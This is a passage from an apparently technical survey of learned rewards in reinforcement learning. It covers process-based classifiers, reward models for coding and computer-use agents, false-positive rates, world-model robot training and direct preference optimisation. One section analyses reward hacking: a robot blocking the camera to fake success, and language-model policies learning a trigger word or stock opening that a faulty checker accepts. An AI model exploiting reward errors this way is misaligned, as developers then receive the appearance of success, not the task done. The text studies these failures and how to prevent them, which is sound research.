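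Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, also used the classifier's scores to train the policy. In each round of their method, *expert iteration*, the policy writes 96 solutions to each training problem, the classifier picks the best, and the policy learns to imitate the chosen solutions. They ran five rounds with a 70-billion-parameter model. For comparison, they also ran the method with solutions chosen by final answer alone. The starting policy was either prompted with five worked examples or fine-tuned on human solutions.

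| Start and selection rule | Wrong answers, single attempt | Wrong answers, classifier-weighted vote of 96 | Faulty reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no further training | 54.3% | 27.8% | not measured |
| Prompted, right final answer | 36.4% | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Prompted, classifier | 31.5% | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Fine-tuned, no further training | 41.1% | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Fine-tuned, right final answer | 35.0% | 14.2% | 3.7% |
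| Fine-tuned, classifier | 31.2% | 12.7% | 3.4% |

The classifier did better than the final answers, which is surprising because it had learned only from them. Uesato and colleagues found that its predictions matched human labels on the reasoning steps 85 per cent of the time, but final-answer labels only 77 per cent. They suspect that the network finds it easier to recognise a bad step than to work out the answer, so the classifier tends to reject solutions that reach the right answer by luck. They warn that this may be peculiar to mathematics, where bad steps seldom lead to right answers. The comparison also somewhat favours the classifier, which picked the best of 96 solutions, while the other rule kept every correct solution or a random one. The figures for faulty reasoning are rough, and the 12.4 per cent could be anything from 2 to 23 per cent, depending on whether one or both annotators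 had to find a mistake.

### Software and computer-use agents

Tests can check an agent's repair to a program, but they are often incomplete or too specific, and they can't rank two attempts that both fail. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, therefore trained a classifier to supplement them. They collected up to 100,000 attempts by several language models and labelled each by whether it passed the project's tests. The classifier reads a whole attempt, which can run to 256,000 tokens, and answers YES or NO. If l_y and l_n are the log-probabilities of the two answers, the score is

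s = exp(l_y) / (exp(l_y) + exp(l_n)) = σ(l_y − l_n),

which is the logistic model again. On attempts by one of the agents, a random success scored higher than a random failure 78 per cent of the time. Choosing the best of 32 attempts by this score raised that agent's success rate from 51.6 to 62.0 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults.

For reinforcement learning, Shum and colleagues added the classifier's score, s, to the test result. An attempt earned 1 + s if it passed the tests, s if it failed them and s − 0.5 if the agent didn't finish. The policy trained on this combined reward solved 54.8 per cent of the 500 tasks, compared with 51.8 per cent for a policy trained on tests alone, a difference of only 15 tasks. It also scored 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points higher on four other benchmarks, where a policy trained on the classifier alone did about as well as the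 one trained on tests alone.

The sum limits the harm a classifier error can do because s lies between 0 and 1, so a failed attempt can never receive a higher reward than one that passed. But when every attempt at a task fails, the classifier's scores alone determine which attempts the policy learns from.

Shum and colleagues also compared two early classifiers that were almost equally good at choosing attempts, with gains of 4.7 and 4.5 points. The policy improved steadily with the first as the reward, but training collapsed with the second. As with best-of-n sampling for text responses, a classifier that was good at selection was not necessarily a good reward for training. The second classifier was worse at separating successes from failures, and its *calibration error*, the average gap between predicted and actual success rates, was three times as large, so the experiment can't show which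 of these caused the collapse. More labels reduced the calibration error from 0.48 with 500 attempts to about 0.07 with 100,000.

Agents that operate graphical interfaces have no equivalent of a software project's tests unless someone writes a check for each task. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) takes its reward from such checks, which are programs that inspect the final state of the computer. The agent in the *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) instead learned some web tasks from a language model's verdicts on whole attempts. On 300 attempts that people had labelled, these verdicts had an F1 score of 83.8 per cent. F1 is the harmonic mean of *precision*, the share of accepted attempts that truly succeeded, and *recall*, the share of successful attempts that were accepted. If precision and recall were equal, about one accepted attempt in six would be a failure.

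UI-TARS-2 reports that manual inspection of the rewards found no substantial sign that the agent was exploiting these errors. It argues that a wrongly accepted attempt still contains many correct steps, and that the benefit of rewarding those outweighs the harm of rewarding the mistakes. This is plausible if the accepted failures are near misses, but not if the policy finds an easy way to get failures accepted.

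Small differences in a reward's accuracy can affect how well the trained agent performs. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) trained the same phone-operating agent with four sources of reward. The agent's best success rate on easy tasks was 54.6 per cent with a rule-based check that was right 94.6 per cent of the time, and 45.4 per cent with a language model that was right 92.2 per cent of the time. With two other language models, both right 88.8 per cent of the time, it was 42.6 and 39.9 per cent. The language models were prompted, not trained on labelled attempts.

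### When most accepted attempts are failures

When successes are rare, a classifier can be highly accurate and still reward mostly failures. Suppose a policy succeeds in 2 per cent of its attempts, and the classifier rewards every success and 5 per cent of failures. Out of 10,000 attempts, it rewards all 200 successes and 490 of the 9,800 failures. It classifies 95.1 per cent of attempts correctly, yet 71 per cent of the attempts it rewards are failures. If the policy succeeded half the time, the same classifier would reward 5,000 successes and 250 failures, so fewer than 5 per cent of the rewarded attempts would be failures.

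If the 490 accepted failures have nothing in common, the policy can still learn. A success earns 1 and a failure earns 0.05 on average, while the average over all attempts is 0.069. A policy-gradient method that subtracts this average therefore makes successes more likely and failures, taken together, less likely. The difference between the two expected rewards is

J = (share of successes accepted) − (share of failures accepted) = 1 − 0.05 = 0.95.

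In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of automatic rewards for language models. They found that random errors, which shrink the signal by a factor J, mostly slow learning, but they can also lower the final result when training time is limited.

The outcome is different if the accepted failures all use the same trick. For example, a robot might move its gripper in front of the camera so that the object seems to be in place. The classifier might accept this because the labelled attempts contained few examples of it, or because it looks like success from that angle. In the example, the trick makes up 4.9 per cent of attempts. Suppose the classifier scores the trick 0.95, true successes 0.8 and all other failures 0, and the developer uses these scores as the reward. Under a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies the probability of each attempt by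 exp(score/β) and rescales.

| Policy | True successes | Trick | Share of failures that use the trick | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before optimisation | 2.0% | 4.9% | 5% | 0.06 |
| β = 0.5 | 7.3% | 24.1% | 26% | 0.29 |
| β = 0.2 | 14.2% | 73.7% | 86% | 0.81 |
| β = 0.05 | 2.0% | 98.0% | 100% | 0.95 |

At first, true successes and the trick both replace ordinary failures. Once few ordinary failures are left, the trick can spread further only by replacing true successes, so the success rate peaks at about 14 per cent and then falls while the average score keeps rising.

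As the policy moves away from the labelled attempts, the same classifier's false-positive rate rises from 5 per cent to almost 100 per cent, because optimisation removes the failures that the classifier recognises and leaves the ones it mistakes for successes.

If the trick and true successes had equal scores, hard optimisation would end with 29 per cent successes and 71 per cent tricks. This split assumes that the policy can choose its outcomes directly, but a robot can choose only what to try. A careful grasp may succeed three times in ten, whereas blocking the camera works every time. The trick then has a higher average score per attempt, and the policy can end up using only the trick.

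Experiments with language models show the same pattern. Egashira and colleagues, whose results Gupta and Joshi summarise, planted errors in the checker for a set of arithmetic tasks. When the word "python" triggered a false positive, the policy's accuracy fell to 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent under a correct checker. A trigger that worked only half the time did not become more common in the policy's outputs. The damage depended on how often the policy produced the trigger at the start of training and how much extra reward the trigger earned. In an experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the policy learned to produce stock openings that a judge accepted, and 94 per cent of its outputs became "Thought Process:". Huang and colleagues found that a policy exploited a fine-tuned judge that generates its verdict as text, but not a classifier that outputs a score directly.

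### Robots that practise in a learned simulator

Training on real robots is slow and expensive, so some researchers train the policy in a *world model*, a network that predicts the video that would result from a sequence of actions. A success classifier can score the predicted video, but an error in either network may make the score wrong.

In *Achieve What You Imagined*, Qiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm on four tasks. Their policy generates a sequence of actions and a video of the task, and a frozen world model predicts a second video showing what those actions would do. The reward increases with how closely the two videos agree pixel by pixel and how closely the last predicted frame matches a picture of the finished task. A frozen classifier also judged the last predicted frame, but only to measure success.

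Qiao and colleagues tried each part of the reward separately and then both together on the task of closing a laptop. In all three runs, the reward rose steadily, while the success rate estimated by the classifier rose sharply, peaked around updates 9 to 11 and then declined. This looks like overoptimisation of the pixel reward. They suggest that the optimised policy may have reached situations that the world model predicts poorly, which would lower the estimate even if the real robot was still improving. The curves don't include real-robot results for individual updates, so they can't show whether the robot got worse.

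On the real robot, reinforcement learning raised success from 22 to 68 per cent on the laptop task, and from 43.4 to 75.1 per cent on average over the four tasks. The classifier's estimates were unreliable even before reinforcement learning. During the initial fine-tuning, the classifier labelled only 6 to 13 per cent of the predicted attempts as successful, while the fine-tuned policy succeeded in 43.4 per cent of real attempts. These figures may come from different checkpoints and mixtures of tasks, but the gap is large. A developer who stopped training when estimated success peaked would have had no good evidence that this was the best policy.

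Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GroundedDream*, used a classifier as the reward. For each group of simulated tasks, they collected 2,500 attempts by the initial policy, trained the classifier on 2,000 and kept 500 to choose a threshold. The classifier estimates the probability of success in short windows of video. An attempt's score is the average of its two highest windows, so a single mistaken window gets only half the weight. The reward is 5 if the score reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. Liu and colleagues chose the threshold with the best macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for successes and failures, and then froze the threshold and classifier.

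The classifier correctly judged 93.6 per cent of 500 new attempts in an ordinary physics simulator. It rejected 8 of 276 successes and accepted 24 of 224 failures, a false-positive rate of 10.7 per cent. Only 8 per cent of the accepted attempts were failures, because more than half of all attempts succeeded. If the policy had succeeded only 2 per cent of the time, the same error rates would have made 84 per cent of the accepted attempts failures. The share of failures among accepted attempts therefore depended as much on the quality of the initial policy as on that of the classifier.

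Liu and colleagues also tested whether the rewards stayed correct during optimisation. At three stages of training on one task, they took the actions from 512 attempts in the world model and replayed them in the physics simulator. The rewards' macro-F1 rose from 70 per cent before training to 73 per cent after 25 rounds and 86 per cent after 50. It should have fallen if the policy had been learning to exploit false positives. This is encouraging, but the test covers only one task and one training run, and a better policy may produce attempts that are easier to judge.

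On four real-robot tasks, average success rose from 31 to 51 per cent, with 200 trials per policy. Training with the same classifier in a less accurate world model reached only 39 per cent, so errors in the predicted video can reduce success as much as errors in the classifier. The world model and classifier stayed fixed as the policy improved, and Liu and colleagues suggest collecting new attempts and updating the world model in future work.

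### New labels, early stopping and stricter thresholds

The most direct remedy is to label attempts by the current policy and retrain the classifier. In the example with the trick, 100 attempts by the initial policy would include about five tricks, while 100 attempts by the policy at β = 0.2 would include about 74, so even a modest number of new labels would include many examples of the classifier's error. More labels can't help if the trick and a true success look identical on camera, in which case the robot needs another camera or sensor.

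Most of the evidence favours relabelling, including Bakshi and Bose's results with a drawer-opening robot. Li and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi cite, fine-tuned a language-model judge on strings that were known to fool it. The average number of false positives during training fell from 655 to 42, and all eight collapses seen with the original judge disappeared. But a new search still found strings that the improved judge accepted 9 to 31 per cent of the time. Uesato and colleagues retrained their classifier after every round when they started from a prompted model, but kept it fixed when they started from a fine-tuned one, because retraining had made no significant difference in preliminary tests. Five rounds of imitation may be too little optimisation for the classifier to become outdated.

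How often the policy needs correct labels depends on how easily it can exploit the errors. Egashira and colleagues alternated between the faulty checker and a correct one. Using the correct checker every ten steps was enough when the planted error had only stalled learning. To prevent a collapse, they needed it every two steps, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger. Which attempts are labelled also matters. When a model's own majority answer served as the label, obtaining true labels for 20 per cent of problems prevented collapse if the developers targeted the problems, but not if they picked them at random.

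Stopping early can also limit the damage, but it needs a measure of true success that doesn't depend on the classifier. The right time to stop varies. In the experiments that Gupta and Joshi collected, the reward diverged from true quality after about 250 steps in one case and 450 in another. Uesato and colleagues could check final answers, so they kept the best of their five rounds, but they chose it on the test problems, which makes the results look slightly too good. For a robot, measuring true success requires real attempts. With 50 attempts per policy and a success rate near one half, the standard error of the difference between two policies is about 10 percentage points, so a moderate decline could easily go unnoticed.

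A stricter threshold reduces false positives but rejects more true successes. Suppose it accepts 60 per cent of successes and 0.5 per cent of failures in the original example. Out of 10,000 attempts, it then accepts 120 successes and 49 failures, so failures receive 29 per cent of the rewards instead of 71 per cent. But J falls from 0.95 to about 0.6, which would slow learning if the errors were random. The better threshold therefore depends on whether the policy can learn to cause the errors. Gupta and Joshi found researchers recommending both high precision and high J, and they regard the disagreement as unresolved. If the trick scores higher than true successes, any threshold that rejects the trick also rejects the successes.

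The phone experiment includes a small test of whether a judge's precision matters. Two judges had the same accuracy, but one had a precision of 93.7 per cent and the other 80.2 per cent. At the best checkpoint, the more precise judge led to a success rate 2.7 points higher on the easy tasks. At the final checkpoint, the success rates on the full set of tasks were tied, so *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* treats the advantage as only suggestive.

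Choosing a threshold well also takes more labels than robot projects often have. Liu and colleagues had 80 attempts for each real-robot task and used 50 to train the classifier, 15 to set the threshold and 15 to test it. At the initial policy's success rate, about ten of the 15 test attempts would be failures. Even if the classifier rejected all ten, its actual false-positive rate could be as high as 26 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level.

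## Optimising the policy without a separate reward model

Any learned reward contains errors, and a policy optimised against it tends to exploit them. Fitting a reward also can't add information about the judge beyond what the labels contain. Researchers have therefore developed methods that train the policy directly on either preference labels or binary labels.

### Direct preference optimisation

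Under a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy π* multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r(x, y)/β) and divides by a constant Z(x) for the prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved this formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β ln(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β ln Z(x).

Nobody can compute Z(x) for real prompts, but both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so the last term cancels in the Bradley–Terry model. The chance of preferring y to y′ becomes

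σ(β ln(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − β ln(π*(y′|x)/π_ref(y′|x))).

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) replaces π* with a trainable policy π and maximises the likelihood of the labels, so a single fit produces the policy. The policy's *implicit reward* is β ln(π/π_ref). Rafailov and colleagues prove that it can represent any reward function up to an added constant for each prompt, and that constant affects neither the comparisons nor the best policy.

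In the earlier example, responses A, B and C had reference probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. If their true rewards are 0, 1 and 2, B beats A in 73 per cent of comparisons, and C beats B equally often. With unlimited labels and β = 1, DPO assigns them probabilities of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34, which is also the policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective. DPO's implicit rewards are −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23, which are the true rewards minus ln Z.

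For each comparison, the gradient raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other. It weights each comparison by the probability that the current implicit reward gives to the wrong ranking, so pairs that the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little effect. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weight, the language model's output could degenerate.

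*Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model* compared DPO with a reward model and PPO on summarising Reddit posts. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61 per cent of the time, against 57 per cent for PPO's. When people compared the two methods' summaries directly, they preferred DPO's 58 per cent of the time. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, DPO's win rate against human-written summaries was 36 per cent and PPO's was 26 per cent, although PPO had used additional unlabelled prompts in training. In a separate task with a known true reward, DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every KL divergence, even when PPO optimised the true reward, so PPO's disadvantage there must come from the optimisation and not from a badly fitted reward. The largest models in these tests had 6 billion parameters.

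### When the two routes agree

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that, with any number of comparisons, DPO and the two-step route have the same optimum under three conditions. The optimiser must solve every step exactly, the reward class must contain exactly the rewards that the policies can express implicitly, and the policy class must contain the best policy.

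Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work out what happens with unlimited data if one or both model classes are too limited:

| | Reward class contains the true reward | Reward class does not |
|---|---|---|
| Policy class contains the best policy | Both routes find it | DPO is at least as good |
| Policy class does not | The two-step route is at least as good | Depends on the classes |

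A small example shows why learning a reward first and then optimising the policy can work better when the policy is limited. Suppose three responses are equally likely under the reference policy and have true rewards of 0, 0 and 2. The policy has one adjustable number t, and its probabilities are always in the ratio 1 : exp(t) : exp(2t). With β = 1, DPO settles at t ≈ 0.9 and picks the best response 64 per cent of the time. The two-step method settles at t ≈ 1.5 and picks it 78 per cent of the time, giving a KL-penalised value of 1.09, compared with 1.05 for DPO. DPO does worse because its policy is fitted to every preference probability, including the tie between the two bad responses. That tie hardly matters once the policy rarely produces either of them.

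A reward model much smaller than the policy may discard distinctions that the policy could have learned from the same labels. InstructGPT, for example, used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train a 175-billion-parameter policy.

DPO and the two-step route also differ when some responses were never compared. DPO's loss depends only on responses that the judge compared. In the example with reference probabilities 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, suppose the judge compares only A and B. The policies (0.38, 0.52, 0.10) and (0.008, 0.012, 0.98) then fit the labels equally well, although their KL divergences from the reference are 0.11 and 2.16. Fitting a reward model doesn't determine C's reward either, but a designer can limit its range. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β = 1, the two-step route gives C a probability of at most 0.16, whereas DPO has no such limit. Alfano, Sapora and colleagues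 (2024), in *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization*, note that developers usually run DPO for only a few passes over the data, to keep probability from drifting to unseen responses.

### Why two steps can beat one

In practice, the two-step route often performs better, even with similar model classes. Swamy and colleagues tested this on the Reddit summaries and tried to keep everything else equal. The reward model started from the same fine-tuned language model as the policy and learned from the same comparisons. For each prompt, the policy generated 25 summaries, the reward model ranked them, and the highest and lowest became a new training pair. They then trained the policy on these pairs with DPO, so both routes used the same optimiser and settings. GPT-4o judged the results.

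The version with a reward model beat the version without one by 10 to 12 percentage points, and the gap stayed roughly constant across different amounts of preference data. A further round with the reward model also improved a policy that DPO had already trained on the same labels, whereas a second pass of DPO did not close the gap. The reward model had no extra human labels, so the new pairs contained no new information about human preferences.

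Swamy and colleagues examined several explanations for the gap. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the win rate, although more samples should have helped if redundant samples merely made the optimisation easier. The gap also did not close with a narrow data set, as it should have if reward models benefited more from varied data. Reward models with a separate output predicted held-out labels better than DPO's implicit reward, and they chose better summaries from a set of candidates. This did not explain why two models with the same starting point and data should differ.

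Learning a separate reward model may help because judging a trajectory can be simpler than generating one. In a maze, an agent learning the reward needs to recognise paths that reach the exit without crossing a wall, while an agent learning the policy directly needs the right direction at every point. If simple functions take fewer examples to learn, the reward model can learn a simple rule from the labels, and reinforcement learning then only has to find a policy that is optimal for some simple rule. DPO has to choose among all policies, including those that are not optimal for any simple reward.

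If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is no simpler than generating. With two-word summaries, the reward model improved the win rate by only about 1 point. It gave no improvement when the true reward was ROUGE-L, a score for word overlap with a reference summary. To compute that score, a judge has to know the reference text, and an agent that knows the text can copy it. A further pass of DPO still raised the ROUGE-L score slightly, so the policy had not reached its maximum. These results support the explanation, though two-word summaries also leave less room for any method to improve. Much smaller reward models also chose among candidates nearly as well as large ones, which suggests that judging summaries is simple.

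Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, dispute one version of this account, in which DPO's implicit reward is inaccurate because the policy must learn to generate good responses to recognise them. They prove that a policy can score every correct response at least δ above every incorrect one without raising its probability of a correct response by more than a factor of exp(δ/β). For δ = 1 and β = 0.1 this factor is about 22,000, so a success rate that starts at 10⁻¹² might rise only to about 2 × 10⁻⁸.

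Razin and colleagues ran an experiment with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. These are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward ranked 99.3 per cent of test pairs correctly, against 98.0 per cent for a reward model with a separate output, even though the policy behind the implicit reward didn't generate a single correct cycle. Difficulty generating correct responses therefore didn't stop it from ranking them. Razin and colleagues instead attribute the weaknesses of implicit rewards to their dependence on particular words. Raising the probability of one response doesn't necessarily raise the probability of a paraphrase, while a separate output is computed from an internal representation that may be similar for both. In tests with six language models, separate reward models usually did better on paraphrased or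 translated responses, but implicit rewards did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

The Hamiltonian result weakens the claim that implicit rewards are always less accurate on such tasks. It also shows why recognising correct answers isn't enough for a policy. A model that recognises every correct cycle but generates none still has to search for one, and can do so through reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling.

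### How many comparisons each route needs

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, calculate the effect of limited data for rewards that are linear in d_R features and policies whose log-probabilities are linear in d_P features, up to normalisation. With n comparisons and good coverage, the loss from estimation is of order

- √(d_R/n) for the two-step route,
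- d_P/(βn) for DPO.

With 100 features of each kind and β = 0.1, ignoring constants, the estimation errors of the two-step route and DPO are 0.32 and 1 for a thousand comparisons, both 0.1 for ten thousand, and 0.01 and 0.001 for a million. DPO's estimation error is therefore smaller with plenty of data, but both routes also lose up to β times the KL divergence between the truly best policy and the reference. If that divergence is 2, this loss can be 0.2, far more than DPO gains from its faster rate. The two-step route can avoid the loss by lowering β almost to zero, but lowering β increases DPO's estimation error. Balancing these two effects for DPO makes both β and the error of order √(d_P/n), so the comparison depends on whether the reward or the policy has fewer features.

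The analysis requires policy features that can express every reward in the class, so d_P is at least as large as d_R unless some reward features are redundant. This favours the two-step route, as Swamy and colleagues would expect. The result changes if the reward features can't represent the true reward. If the best linear reward is off by up to ε, the two-step bound gains a term of 2ε that more data can't remove. In DPO, lowering β as the data grow can shrink the corresponding term, if the policy class is still good enough.

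Shi and colleagues found a larger gap for sparse rewards, where only k of d features matter. DPO's estimation error is at least of order d/n, while a reward fit that looks for a sparse solution achieves (k ln d)/n. With d = n = 10,000 and k = 10, these are 1 and about 0.009. DPO can't exploit the sparsity in the same way because expressing the reward through the policy's parameters distorts that structure. Searching over all sets of k features takes a lot of computation, but a more practical penalty still achieves √((k ln d)/n), or about 0.1. An ordinary maximum-likelihood fit has no such advantage because it doesn't use the knowledge that the reward is sparse.

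### Whole trajectories and luck

DPO extends to episodes with many steps if π(τ) stands for the product of the policy's action probabilities along a trajectory. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025), in *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, use this idea without a reference policy:

P(τ is preferred to τ′) = σ(α(ln π(τ) − ln π(τ′))),

where α has the role of β. If actions have certain outcomes, the agent chooses a trajectory by choosing its actions, and the earlier derivation still works. In a random environment the agent can't choose its luck, so the equivalence breaks down. Khorasani and colleagues prove that their loss recovers the best policy, but for whole trajectories the proof treats every trajectory's probability as freely adjustable, which is possible only with deterministic transitions.

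Suppose an agent can take a sure 0 or a gamble that gives +5 a quarter of the time and −1 otherwise. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, but under the Bradley–Terry model the judge prefers its outcome to the sure 0 in only 45 per cent of comparisons. The loss gives a won gamble and a lost one the same score, because the agent took the same action in both. With α = 1, the fitted policy gambles 45 per cent of the time, and with α = 0.1 only 12 per cent. A fitted reward can give the two outcomes separate values, and a planner given the odds then chooses the gamble. Comparing single actions would also avoid the problem, but only if the judge considers everything that might follow each action.

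Khorasani and colleagues nonetheless got good results in a random environment, a 5-by-5 grid where 40 per cent of moves went in the opposite direction. Their agent learned faster than one trained with PPO on a fitted reward, and came close to one trained with PPO on the true reward. Each label was the majority vote of 500 simulated judges, which removes most of the noise. The comparison also seems to favour the direct method, because the published settings let it use a newly labelled pair of trajectories at each of up to 100,000 updates, while the reward model was fitted to pairs collected beforehand, about 5,000 or 10,000 judging by the number of steps. The fresh labels may therefore explain part of the difference. In tests on simulated robots, Alfano and colleagues found that most of eight existing direct methods performed poorly when labels were noisy or the trajectories varied in quality.

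### A good-or-bad label as the reward

With binary labels, the agent can use the label as the reward. The simplest method is a *policy gradient*, which Chatterji and colleagues used in their grid experiment. A trajectory's probability is the product of the policy's action probabilities, π(τ), and the environment's transition probabilities, and only π(τ) depends on the policy's parameters. The gradient of the success rate is therefore the average of y·∇ln π(τ), where y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The agent can estimate this gradient from its own episodes without knowing the transition probabilities, and chance variation averages out over many episodes. However, each new batch of episodes needs new labels, and if a batch contains no successes, the estimated gradient is zero.

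*Success conditioning* is even simpler: the agent discards the failures and learns to imitate the actions in the successful episodes. If Q(s, a) is the chance of success after taking action a in state s, and V(s) the chance of success from s under the old policy π₀, the new policy is

π₊(a|s) = π₀(a|s)·Q(s, a)/V(s).

In the two-action example, where AA, AB and BB succeed 90, 50 and 10 per cent of the time, an agent that tosses a coin at each step succeeds half the time. Imitating its successes raises the success rate to 66 per cent, and a second round raises it to 74 per cent.

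Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that this update exactly maximises the first-order estimate of improvement, subject to a limit on the χ² divergence between the new and old policies. The data determine the limit. In every state, this divergence equals the *action influence*, which is the variance of Q(s, a) over the old policy's actions divided by V(s)². The success rate from that state rises by at least the same fraction. At the first step of the two-action example, A succeeds 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent, so the action influence is 0.16. The success rate actually rises by 32 per cent, because the policy also improves at the second step.

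Exact success conditioning therefore never makes the policy worse, but may hardly change it. Russo's example has two actions that succeed 49.5 and 50.5 per cent of the time. Starting from equal probabilities, one round raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005. Developers can detect such a small change without new labels by measuring how far the policy moved. The method also can't discover an action the old policy never took. If the original judgement was a score, counting only high scores as successes can speed up learning but may change the goal. In the gambling example, a threshold of 4 would teach the agent to gamble however bad a loss was.

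*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces MaxRL, which changes the objective instead. Here "likelihood" means the probability p(x) that the policy produces a correct answer to problem x. It has nothing to do with the fit of a reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average of p(x), while MaxRL aims to maximise the average of ln p(x). The gradient of ln p is ∇p/p, so hard problems count for more. The logarithm also has the expansion

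ln p = −Σ (1 − p)^k / k, summed over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on,

where (1 − p)^k is the chance that k attempts all fail. Ordinary reinforcement learning optimises only the first term.

If K of N attempts at a problem succeed, an ordinary policy gradient sums ∇ln π over the successes and divides by N, whereas MaxRL divides by K. On average, this gives exactly the gradient of the first N terms of the expansion of ln p, so more attempts bring the objective closer to ln p as well as reducing noise. The gradient of ln p is the average of ∇ln π over successful attempts, so MaxRL follows the same direction as a first step of success conditioning on each problem.

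The table shows how strongly each objective weights a given improvement in p. GRPO, a common method for training reasoning models, divides by the standard deviation of the labels.

| Success rate p | Ordinary policy gradient | GRPO | MaxRL, 16 attempts | Exact ln p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 10 | 15 | 100 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 3.3 | 8.1 | 10 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

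MaxRL did better than GRPO and another policy-gradient method on all the models and tasks tested. On mathematics problems with a perfect checker, it used repeated attempts at test time up to 20 times as efficiently as GRPO. With an imperfect checker, the extra weight MaxRL gives to hard problems could do harm. If the policy can't solve a problem and the checker accepts one wrong answer in a hundred, MaxRL gives the accepted wrong answers about 15 times the weight that an ordinary policy gradient would.

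### What a learned reward buys

Methods that use the binary label as the reward need a label for every new attempt. A learned reward can score attempts that nobody has labelled, which is how Swamy and colleagues obtained 25 scored summaries per prompt. In the Atari experiments of Christiano and colleagues, people needed about six hours per game to compare clips, at four seconds a pair. Comparing every clip from training would have taken about 1,100 hours. A developer can also reuse the learned reward to train another policy, although it may work less well there.

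When a program can check each attempt as quickly as the agent produces it, as with mathematics problems that have known answers, a learned reward would add errors and save almost no labelling effort during training. It can still help by ranking attempts when all of them fail and, after training, by choosing which answer to submit when nobody knows the right one.
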